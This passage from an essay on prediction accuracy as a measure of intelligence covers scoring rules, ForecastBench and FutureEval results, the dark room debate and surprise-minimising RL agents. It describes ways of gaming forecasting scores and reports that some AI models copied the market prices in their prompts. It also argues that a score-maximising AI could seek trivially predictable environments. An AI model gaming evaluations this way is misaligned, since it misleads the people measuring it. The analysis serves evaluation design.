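The term $(f-p)^2$ is the penalty for forecasting anything other than $p$. The term $p(1-p)$ is error due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and it is largest for events with a probability of 50%.

*If Anyone Builds It* prefers the logarithmic score because it is the only proper rule that gives the same total however the tester divides up the questions. An agent gets the same score for one forecast about whether the sky will be blue and the ground dry as for separate forecasts about each. Metaculus, a forecasting website, prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences. If one forecaster gave a 1% chance to something that then happens and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. But anyone who gives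 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no number of later successes can make up for it. A tester who uses logarithmic scores has to either forbid forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% or accept that risk.

A tester can easily make a proper score improper by accident. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always saying 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. They wrote that the index was proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does, but withdrew the claim after a reader questioned it. On a single question, the index equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome, which is the obvious rule again. The mistake doesn't affect anyone's rank, and forecasters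 scored over hundreds of questions gain almost nothing by exaggerating their confidence, but a tester who rewarded them by the index on each question separately would get overconfident answers.

Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observe that proper rules ensure honesty when forecasters are paid their scores, but that most real forecasting takes place in competitions, where only rank counts. For example, if a hundred forecasters know that an event has a 60% chance, and ninety-nine of them say so, the last one has a better chance of taking a single prize by saying 100%, which wins outright three times out of five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe this incentive in Metaculus tournaments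 that paid only the top few places. A closely watched leaderboard probably has a similar effect on AI developers, even without prize money.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Finley then reported that more than 95% of the forecasts had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the argument that followed, puts the results into one table:

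| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

(The monthly figures that Murphy reprints add up to the same four numbers.) Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who said "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

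Gilbert's imaginary forecaster is a *baseline*, meaning the score that a trivial predictor gets on the same questions. *Skill* is accuracy in excess of the baseline. Testers usually divide it by the largest excess possible, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline:

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect accuracy} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{2708 - 2752}{2803 - 2752} = \frac{-44}{51} \approx -0.86$$

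This calculation is also misleading, because it makes Finley's forecasts look much worse than useless when they contained information. A tornado followed 28% of the warnings but fewer than 1% of the all-clears, and a forecaster who always says "no tornado" never warns anyone.

Finley's contemporaries tried other measures. Gilbert left out the correct all-clears, which were easy, and subtracted the hits expected from the same number of random warnings, which gave Finley a score of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (28 out of 51) and subtracted the share of quiet periods with a false alarm (72 out of 2,752), for a score of 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a third formula, which gave 0.142. The modern Heidke skill score uses the formula above with random warnings as the baseline. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an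 Australian weather research group, gives Finley a Heidke score of 36%.

Scoring probabilities removes much of the disagreement between −0.86 and the other scores. Suppose Finley had said "28%" in place of every warning and "0.85%" in place of every all-clear, which is how often tornadoes followed each. His average Brier score would have been 0.01533. The natural baseline is to say 1.8%, the overall frequency of tornadoes, every time, which scores 0.01786. Finley's forecasts remove about 14% of the baseline's error, so his skill score is 0.14. This equals Doolittle's score, as it always does for a table of this kind. It slightly overstates Finley's skill, since he couldn't have known those frequencies in advance. Most of the absurdity came from having to answer yes or no. When tornadoes are this rare, forecasters get the most answers right by almost never predicting one, however much they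 know.

The baseline for A is always saying "lit", which is right 100% of the time, so A has no skill. (The formula gives 0/0 because no improvement was possible.) B's skill depends on the climate. If it rains on one day in five, always saying "dry" is right 80% of the time and B's skill score is zero. If it rains on half of days, always saying "dry" is right only 50% of the time and B's score is 0.6. C's score would be 0.3 if "yes" and "no" were equally common answers. B therefore ranks above C in a wet place and below it in a dry one, which is much more sensible than ranking them by raw accuracy.

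The tester still has to choose the baseline, and a weak one makes everybody look skilful. Where wet days come in runs, for instance, B would find it harder to beat someone who always predicted that tomorrow's weather would be the same as today's.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Under a proper rule, an agent expects its best score on a question when it reports what it believes, but it may still gain by skipping some questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the average Brier score. Suppose a forecaster has an average of 0.16 and knows that an event has a 50% chance. The best forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens and makes the average worse. More generally, a forecaster who knows that the true chance is p expects a score of p(1 − p). This is above 0.16 whenever p is between 20% and 80%, so this forecaster should skip all those questions. Forecasts between 40% and 60%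 make the average worse whatever happens. A forecast of 45%, for example, scores about 0.20 at best, when the event doesn't happen.

C could therefore improve its average by dropping the closest elections and taking up lamp-watching. (An agent that can act could go further and move to an easier environment.)

Subtracting the average score of other forecasters on the same question helps, but it changes which questions are worth skipping. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question on which the crowd says 5% and one forecaster knows that the event won't happen. A forecast of 0% would get a perfect score but beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so a good forecaster would protect their average by skipping the question.

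Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes this problem but creates another, because forecasters can now gain by copying the crowd. Suppose three people say 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. Someone who knows nothing about the subject but submits the average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25 and beats that average. Metaculus once used a points system that favoured answering many questions, and Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of its top ten forecasters at the time had done worse per question than the crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, described an even easier method. On many Metaculus questions at that time, people could make forecasts that were sure to earn points even if they were as wrong as possible, although the scoring rule was proper.

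Any score relative to other people can also be sabotaged. A forecaster can open a dozen fake accounts and make terrible predictions with them, which lowers the average that everyone else is compared with.

The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same questions and score all of them. If an agent leaves a blank, the tester can fill in 50%. Under a proper scoring rule, the agent then can't expect a better score from leaving a blank than from giving its honest forecast. Filling in the crowd's forecast would be more generous, but it would reward agents for skipping questions whenever they knew less than the crowd.

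It is harder to give agents the same questions when they make their forecasts at different times. Testing a model trained in 2026 on the events of 2024 would be unfair, because its training data may include the outcomes. Comparing it with a forecaster from 2024 therefore means using different questions for each and estimating how hard each set was.

### ForecastBench

The best-known attempt to solve these problems for AI is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are only about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 200 of the questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters beat every AI system in that first comparison.

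Each round now has 500 yes-or-no questions. The benchmark generates half of them from data series, such as whether an inflation measure will have risen by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or a crowd forecast already exists. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for difficulty, so that a bad forecast costs less on a hard question and a good one earns less on an easy question. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. For the others, a statistical model uses everyone's answers to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the forecasters together. (Gamez's adjustment for complexity serves a similar purpose.)

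To prevent AI systems from gaining by skipping questions, the benchmark lists only those that answer at least 95% of them on its leaderboard, and it enters a forecast of 50% for any they miss (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Dominus also reports that when the institute tested the difficulty adjustment on simulated forecasters, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with their true abilities, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Even with the adjustment, a batch of hard questions slightly favors weak forecasters, because the average forecaster loses less to the market on questions that are hard for the market than on easy ones.

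None of this prevents a system from copying the market's forecast. Systems on the main leaderboard may see that forecast, and Bastani and colleagues found that several models repeated it. The answers from GPT-4.5, then the highest-ranked AI system, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it was given, and 26 of its 122 answers matched exactly.

The obvious baseline for these questions is therefore the market price, which is hard to beat. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price on the day the forecasts were due. In 442 cases the forecasts were significantly worse, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh, because the price in the prompt was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a program that copied the older price. Without a price, the benchmark's own test models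 scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price in the prompt they scored 68.1, and they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for people. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so their skill score against that baseline is 0.67. The market scored 0.100, so their skill score against it is only 0.17.

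### AI and expert forecasters in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert humans. In October 2025, superforecasters still led GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against its 0.101 (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August it led them on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index.

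"Statistically indistinguishable" can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little evidence to separate them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasises the second possibility. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update. The AI systems keep improving and have answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

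The published scores also drift over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and couldn't change. Dominus explains that the index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, and newer questions had been harder. Scores from the same date can still be compared, but a graph of the index over time could wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were getting worse.

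Metaculus avoids most of these problems by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time, in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the average score of a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
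| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny, and a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The improvement also seems real. For spring 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, well above the −20 of a year earlier. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

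Other contests are just as close. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if one party wins the election, among the remaining challenges. Conditional questions are closer to the ones an agent has to answer about consequences before it acts.

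### FutureX and Musk's claim

FutureX (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is another benchmark of future events, for AI agents that search for information before they answer. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), it runs weekly and has four levels of difficulty. Questions with a few options make up 10% of the overall score, and questions that have several correct answers and require wide searching make up 20%. Open-ended questions make up 30% if they are about things that change little and 40% if they are about volatile things. An agent that answered every question correctly on the two easier levels and none on the others would score only 30%.

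These weights stop an agent from getting a high score on easy questions alone, but they don't subtract a baseline. Someone who guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time. On a question about something that hardly changes, last week's answer may well still be right.

While promoting Grok 4's performance on the FutureX benchmark in 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, claimed that the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence. The benchmark result is not evidence for this, because it only shows how well Grok 4 answered one set of questions. Showing that prediction is the best measure would require comparing it with other measures.

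ForecastBench poses a problem for Musk's claim. A program that copies market prices needs only a line or two of code and understands nothing, yet on market questions it predicts at least as well as three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard. If predictive ability measured intelligence, the program would be more intelligent than most of those systems. Using the market as the baseline rightly reduces the program's score to about zero, but the score then measures what an agent adds to other people's predictions. An agent that worked out the same probabilities by itself would also score about zero.

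## Decide who chooses the environment

A tester can give every forecaster the same questions by writing a list. This does not work for a cat, because what it has to predict in the next hour depends on whether it stays on the sofa or goes out to hunt, and the cat decides that. An agent that acts can therefore raise its accuracy by going where there is little to predict, which a pure forecaster cannot do.

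### Entropy and the best possible score

The logarithmic score shows how much an agent can gain by moving. Suppose that outcome $i$ has a true probability of $p_i$, and that an agent knows all these probabilities and reports them honestly. It scores $\ln p_i$ whenever outcome $i$ happens, so its average score is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -H$$

$H$ is the *entropy* of the outcomes, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Because the logarithmic score is proper, no agent with the same information can expect to score higher than $-H$.

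| What the agent predicts | Calculation | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp that nobody switches off | 1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Rain, when the chance is 80% | 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 | −0.50 |
| A fair coin | 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 | −0.69 |

The Brier score puts the three in the same order, with unavoidable errors of 0, 0.16 and 0.25.

An agent with mistaken beliefs does worse. If it reports probabilities $q_i$ instead of the true ones, its average score is

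$$-H - D, \quad \text{where } D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

$D$ is the penalty for being wrong about the probabilities, and it is zero only if the agent has them all right. An agent can therefore improve its score by learning, which reduces $D$, or by moving somewhere with a lower $H$. Moving can easily improve the score more. A poor forecaster who gives this lamp only a 61% chance of staying lit will score ln 0.61, or −0.49, which is still better than the score of a perfect forecaster of the rain. An agent that cared only about its score would therefore move to the most predictable environment it could find and stay there.

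Subtracting a baseline removes this incentive, since a baseline that always says "lit" also scores 0. But the agent can still raise its score by choosing what to predict. It could put a pack of cards in an order it has memorised, then predict each card before turning it over. On the first card, a baseline that gives every card the same chance scores ln(1/52), or −3.95, while the agent scores 0. The agent looks very skilled, although it knows only the order it arranged itself. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) splits predictive power into what the environment's own regularity provides and what the agent's actions add, which might help a tester notice such tricks.

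### The dark room problem

Brain researchers have run into the same problem. *Predictive processing* is a family of theories on which the brain's main aim is to reduce prediction error. The neuroscientist Karl Friston goes further with the *free-energy principle*, in which he proposes that all living things act to avoid surprise. "Surprise" here is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so it is greater when the creature's model gave a sensation a lower probability. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, and a creature can calculate it from what it senses. The problem is to explain why a creature that avoids surprise would ever leave a dark, silent room, where little would surprise it.

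Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debated this in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton presented a dilemma. If the probabilities are the frequencies of raw sensations, a creature should find the dullest place it can, or block its senses. If the creature can interpret its sensations in any way, some interpretation will make any behaviour unsurprising, and the theory becomes true by definition.

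Friston replied that the problem rests on confusing two quantities. $H(s)$ is the entropy of the sensations, which is low in a dark room. $H(s|m)$ is their average surprise given the creature's model $m$, which can be high in the same room. A creature that expects light, noise and company will find the darkness surprising. In the terms used above, $H$ is zero but $D$ is large. If the creature gives only a 1% chance to another minute of darkness, it scores ln 0.01, or −4.61, for every minute it stays, which is much worse than it would score predicting coin tosses.

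This works only if the creature doesn't learn. An ordinary learner would soon expect the darkness, $D$ would shrink to almost nothing, and the room would be ideal again. The expectation of light and company therefore has to withstand a lot of evidence. Friston explains that evolution shapes such expectations to suit the places where a species can survive. Animals that evolved to live in caves, for example, do stay in the dark.

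Thornton was not satisfied, and invented four robots to film a football match. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture:

- MIN1 thinks in terms of light and solid objects. It finds the blob a little odd and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the edge.
- MIN2 thinks that pictures normally consist of blobs, so it does nothing.
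- MIN3 expects neighbouring pixels to differ. It wanders off and ends up in a back room, looking at a tartan flag.
- MIN4 understands football and the world about as well as a person does. It realises that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Thornton concluded that "reduce surprise" is compatible with almost any behaviour until someone specifies the model. Friston answered that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. Clark partly agreed but pointed out that someone must first decide what the robots are for and the period over which to average.

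Even a creature with suitable expectations might behave strangely if it only ever sought what it expected. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, discusses an example from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. By this logic, someone who has always been poor should turn down a winning lottery ticket, because being rich would be such a surprise. Sims suggests that a deeper expectation of having food and resources could outweigh the expectation of poverty. That is possible, but it brings back Thornton's worry, because a theorist who can decide afterwards which expectation was deeper can explain either accepting or refusing the ticket.

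### Hunger, optimism and curiosity

Sun and Firestone (2020) renewed the argument in *The Dark Room Problem*. They begin with the obvious reply that a person in the room would get hungry. They then quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who observes that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict because it gets worse until the person dies. Someone who foresaw every stage of this would make no prediction errors. People leave the room because they dislike being hungry, and a theory based only on prediction error leaves out dislike.

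Friston had suggested that creatures also make predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". Sun and Firestone grant that this prediction would get the creature out of the room, but object that such predictions would explain anything else just as easily. One could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Noam Chomsky made a similar objection to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, meaning roughly reward. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves in private are reinforcing themselves. Chomsky replied that if "reinforcement" covers whatever anybody likes doing, the word no longer explains anything.

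In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) tried to make the self-predictions more specific. They argue that creatures are born with some *optimistic predictions*, for example that their blood sugar will be adequate. A creature is very confident in this prediction and keeps it even in a famine, so it can remove the error only by finding food. Confidence in other predictions changes with circumstances. On their account, a hunger striker has temporarily become more confident in a social or political expectation than in the expectation of food. This is a better answer to Klein than "I don't linger in dark rooms", because biologists can measure blood sugar and every mammal must regulate it.

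Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that curiosity can also lead the creature to leave the room. Leaving increases prediction error for a while, but what the creature learns outside may reduce its errors later. In their mathematics, a creature minimises *expected free energy* over a sequence of future actions and observations. One part of this quantity favours actions that should teach the creature something, so it seeks out new experiences. They say such models make testable predictions, for instance about where people will move their eyes, but concede that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

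The logarithmic score by itself gives much weaker support to curiosity. A creature that already knows the room and can stay there for good scores 0 every minute, and learning cannot improve on that. Knowledge of the outside world reduces its errors only if it will have to leave one day, perhaps because the food will run out. As an argument about accuracy alone, the reply from curiosity therefore depends on the reply from hunger. People who build artificial agents can add curiosity themselves. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes one such agent, which was kept out of the dark room by adjusting a scaling parameter.

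In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add a nutrient drip, a thermostat and anything else the body needs to the room, and call it the Homeostatic Room. Every optimistic prediction about the body comes true there, yet few people would want to stay. A defender of the theory could add predictions about seeing friends and going for hikes. But an ascetic's predictions would include solitary meditation instead, and choosing the right predictions for anyone requires knowing what they want. Sun and Firestone conclude that the theory has brought desires back under another name.

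They also describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out, so takes less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If people act to make their predictions come true, this person should drink more. As for curiosity, they complain that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long run is, and they doubt that a dying patient takes one last exciting trip in order to make better predictions. Klein makes a related point in an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing* (2020): getting the right answer in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching.

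Van de Cruys and colleagues are right that everyday explanations can be circular too. "She gave to charity because she wanted to" explains very little. But Sun and Firestone argue more convincingly that prediction error can't replace desire altogether. The optimistic predictions get a creature out of the dark room because they function as desires, including by persisting when the evidence is against them.

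### Motivation and measurement

The exchange is about what motivates creatures, while a tester wants to know how much an agent's accuracy reveals about its intelligence. People can be accurate without being motivated by accuracy, and Gamez could measure their predictions whether or not the free-energy principle is true.

Even if Friston is right that no human would choose to stay in a dark room, anything that did live there would get a near-perfect score for prediction accuracy. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) says that humans don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, but that a bat might. A beetle that spends its life in a cave, at the same temperature all year, has less to predict than a fox. An accuracy score will tend to rank the beetle above the fox, even though the beetle never chose an easy environment.

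Friston's answer makes accuracy a worse measure. If evolution fits each species' expectations to its surroundings, $D$ will be small for every well-adapted creature, and their scores will differ mostly because of $H$, which depends on where they live and what they can sense. In the 2012 debate, Friston said that one could in principle rank the creatures of a wood by their average surprise, since this is just the entropy of their sensations over time. He meant a ranking of how well adapted they are, and Clark doubted even that, because they all survive there. It would not work as a ranking of intelligence, because it would probably put a worm ahead of a crow.

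Thornton's robots have the same problem in a single environment. MIN2 is the least surprised because its model of the world is so crude that almost any picture fits it. MIN4 is the only one that understands what is happening, yet it scores very badly. This is a reason to be wary of any measure in which the agent's own model determines what counts as an outcome. A tester could avoid the problem by asking all four robots the same question, such as whether the referee will stop the match in the next minute.

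Optimistic predictions cause a different problem. An animal that keeps expecting plenty of food during a famine is wrong every day, and an accuracy score would count these errors against it. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, however, these errors make the animal look for food. A tester therefore has to separate an agent's forecasts from its aims. This is fairly easy with people, because the tester can ask how hungry they expect to be tonight if they stay at home. With an animal, or an AI system whose internal states nobody fully understands, it may be unclear whether a given signal represents a forecast or an aim.

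Motivation does matter when the score is the goal. A fox doesn't know that anyone is measuring its accuracy, but developers can train an AI system to get the highest score it can. Such a system has the motive that the dark room problem assumes, and probably lacks the hunger or boredom that would make a person leave the room.

### The agent's normal environment

One option is to test each agent in the environment where it already lives. In *P*, Gamez adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its "normal environment". This approach is most clearly useful for animals. In an earlier paper, Gamez considers a test for comparing people with pigeons. It could include arithmetic and spatial reasoning, which both species might manage, but pigeons are much better at navigating long distances, so perhaps it should include that too. The examiner would have to add a speciality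 for every new species, and the test would become an arbitrary collection of tasks. Testing pigeons as they go about their lives avoids this problem.

But an animal's normal environment can change while the animal stays the same. Suppose someone moves a tiger from a forest to a cage where meals arrive at four o'clock every day. After a few weeks, its predictions will be much more accurate on average, but it will be no more intelligent than before.

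Gamez has a partial defence against this. The formula in the earlier paper sums over the distinct states of the environment instead of averaging over time, and it treats two states as the same if the agent can't tell them apart. To an agent in a dark room, every minute is the same state, so it gets credit for the room only once, however long it stays. Gamez also adjusts for the complexity of the predictions, which reduces the credit further. But the tiger's score is still wrong. The cage has far fewer distinct states than the forest, so the sum falls and the tiger appears to have become less intelligent. Gamez accepts that any score is relative to the environments in which the tester measured it. If so, the tester can't say which of two tigers is more intelligent when only one of them lives in a cage.

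It is often unclear what an AI system's normal environment would be. A chess program normally plays chess only because its developers decided that it should. If they also want a high score, they have an incentive to describe its normal environment as one where it does well.

### A set of environments imposed by the examiner

An examiner can prevent this by putting every agent in the same environments, but that can be unfair. Gamez gives the example of a robot, a dog and a human in one room. The robot's distance sensors could give it at most a flat map of objects at its own height, and the dog's colour vision is limited.

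A question about which coloured light will come on next favours the human. A question about where the smell of meat will be strongest in a minute favours the dog, and one about how many centimetres away the wall will be after the next turn of the wheels favours the robot. An equal mix of the three wouldn't be neutral either, because the examiner chose the categories. Most examiners are human and are likely to think of more questions about colours than about smells.

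Gamez's remedy, which is to score each agent on its own later internal states, avoids testing the robot on colours but doesn't make the comparison fair. If a ball is bouncing around the room, the human and the dog can follow it and predict its path. The robot detects the ball only when it passes at the height of the sensors, so its appearances are very hard to predict, however good the robot's program is. With a camera and the same ability to find patterns, the robot would do better. Gamez accepts that agents with richer senses will get higher scores, but objects to reward-based measures because they give a strong agent a higher score than a weak one with the same plan. Favouring agents with better senses looks like the same fault. Weaker senses can also make prediction easier, since a robot with all its sensors switched off has no changes in sensory input to predict, as if it were in a dark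 room.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) asks how crucial the interface is in a test for any kind of subject (machine, animal or plant), and whether one test could suit subjects that work at very different speeds. A sensible approach is to give every agent the same pattern but translate the signals. The examiner could present a sequence such as X, X, Y, X, X, Y to the human as red and blue lights, to the dog as two smells and to the robot as a wall that is near or far away. The translation will never be perfect, since smells linger longer than lights, but the examiner can slow the sequence down until each agent can reliably tell X from Y.

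Even in an imposed environment, an agent that can move may find a quiet corner and stay there. The examiner can prevent this by asking about every part of the environment, including those the agent avoids. That was possible in Gamez's small mazes, but in a real forest the examiner would have to use a representative sample.

A set of environments imposed on the agent can also include too many that are as easy to predict as a dark room. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the agent no choice of environment, but *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes the criticism that it gives a very high weight to the simplest problems. If the formula scored predictions, predicting a lamp that is always lit would count for more than almost any other task in the set.

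### Testing agents at home and away

An examiner could also use both kinds of environment. Take two fish, one from a cave and one from a mountain stream, and suppose that a tester can somehow read off the probability that each gives to the current getting stronger in the next minute. Both fish can feel currents, so the question is fair to their senses. The current gets stronger in 1% of minutes in the cave and 30% in the stream, and there are no warning signs. Each fish simply expects the frequency it is used to. Their average logarithmic scores would be:

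| | In the cave | In the stream | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave fish (expects 1%) | −0.06 | −1.39 | −0.72 |
| Stream fish (expects 30%) | −0.37 | −0.61 | −0.49 |

The cave fish wins easily if the tester scores each fish at home, with −0.06 against the stream fish's −0.61, but the stream fish wins if the tester scores both fish in both places. Neither result reflects intelligence, because the two fish are doing exactly the same thing. The cave fish is ahead at home because its home is more predictable. It falls behind overall because it is nearly certain and often wrong in the stream, and the logarithmic score penalizes that heavily.

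The tester would learn more by leaving the fish in their new surroundings for a week and then scoring them again. If the cave fish now expects a stronger current 30% of the time, its score in the stream will have risen from −1.39 to −0.61, the best any fish could do there. If the stream fish still expects 30% in the cave, it has learned nothing. The cave fish would then have shown an ability to adapt that the stream fish lacked, which no test in their home waters could have revealed.

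An agent's score in its home environment shows how well it copes there. That score should come with the baseline for that environment, because an agent can score well in a predictable place without being intelligent. Comparisons between agents should use their scores in new environments after a fixed time to learn. With AI systems, the examiner can choose these environments after the developers have finished training, just as ForecastBench uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. The method has limits with animals, because many would be too frightened to learn in a strange place and some would die there.

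## See what agents do when rewarded for accuracy

AI researchers have built programs that learn by earning rewards for accurate predictions or for getting into predictable situations. Other programs earn rewards for their prediction errors, because errors show where there may be something to learn. How these programs behave shows which ways of gaming a measure learning systems actually find.

### Agents that seek calm

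Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to do roughly what Friston says all living things do. (The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".) The agent keeps a record of the situations it has met since the game began and uses it to estimate how probable each situation is. After every move it receives the reward

$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the new situation and $p_{t-1}$ is the agent's estimate from everything before it. This is the logarithmic score, used as a reward. In Tetris, for instance, a simple estimate treats each square of the board separately. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, it adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward when it is empty and ln 0.1 = −2.30 when it is full.

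The agent got no points for clearing rows, yet it learned to play Tetris almost perfectly. New blocks keep falling, so the player has to keep clearing rows to stop the board from filling with unfamiliar patterns. In the shooting game Doom, agents with the same reward learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started each round sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in these games. In Tetris they built ever more varied heaps of blocks, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

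Seeking calm can even take planning. In one game, enemies chase the agent through a house with a safe room whose doors move between rounds. Searching for the doors exposes the agent to surprises at first, but the room is very predictable inside. The agent didn't explore enough to discover this by itself. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors despite the early surprises.

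All these worlds become disordered if the agent does nothing. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy of a calm-seeking agent and a novelty-seeking agent with that of a random agent, then adding the two differences. A negative total means there is more disorder to remove than to add. In Tetris, the calm-seeker's entropy was 11.9 below the random agent's and the novelty-seeker's was 1.5 above it, for a total of −10.4. In Berzerk, an Atari game, the differences were −2.9 and +17.2, for a total of +14.3. Most Atari games lacked a clearly negative total, so Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on them.

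In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put an agent rewarded for keeping its surroundings predictable in a maze where nothing else moved. The agent stood still, as in the dark room argument, and had no hunger to drive it out. In another game, where butterflies moved at random, an agent with the same objective learned to catch them. It was rewarded only because fewer butterflies left less to predict, though its behaviour looked like skilful hunting.

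The calm-seeking agents' prediction scores are weak evidence of understanding. The Tetris agent has a very crude model of the game, a table of how often each square has been full, and it predicts the board well because it controls the board well. The agent in the maze predicts well without doing anything.

The table can also act as a goal instead of a forecast. When Berseth and colleagues filled it in advance with a checkerboard pattern, the agent tried to build a checkerboard out of Tetris blocks. The optimistic predictions that Van de Cruys and colleagues use to explain why creatures leave the dark room work in much the same way.

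### Agents that switch between calm and surprise

Hugessen and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of agent. Theirs decides at the start of each game whether to seek or avoid surprise. It usually picks whichever has worked better so far, but sometimes tries the other again. To judge how well a choice worked, it compares the entropy $H$ of what it saw with the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ that a randomly acting agent would see:

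$$\text{feedback} = \left| \frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}} \right|$$

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 100. If avoiding surprise lowers entropy to 95 and seeking surprise raises it to 140, the feedback is 0.05 for avoiding and 0.40 for seeking, so the agent will mostly seek surprise. The idea is that an agent should push entropy in whichever direction it has more influence.

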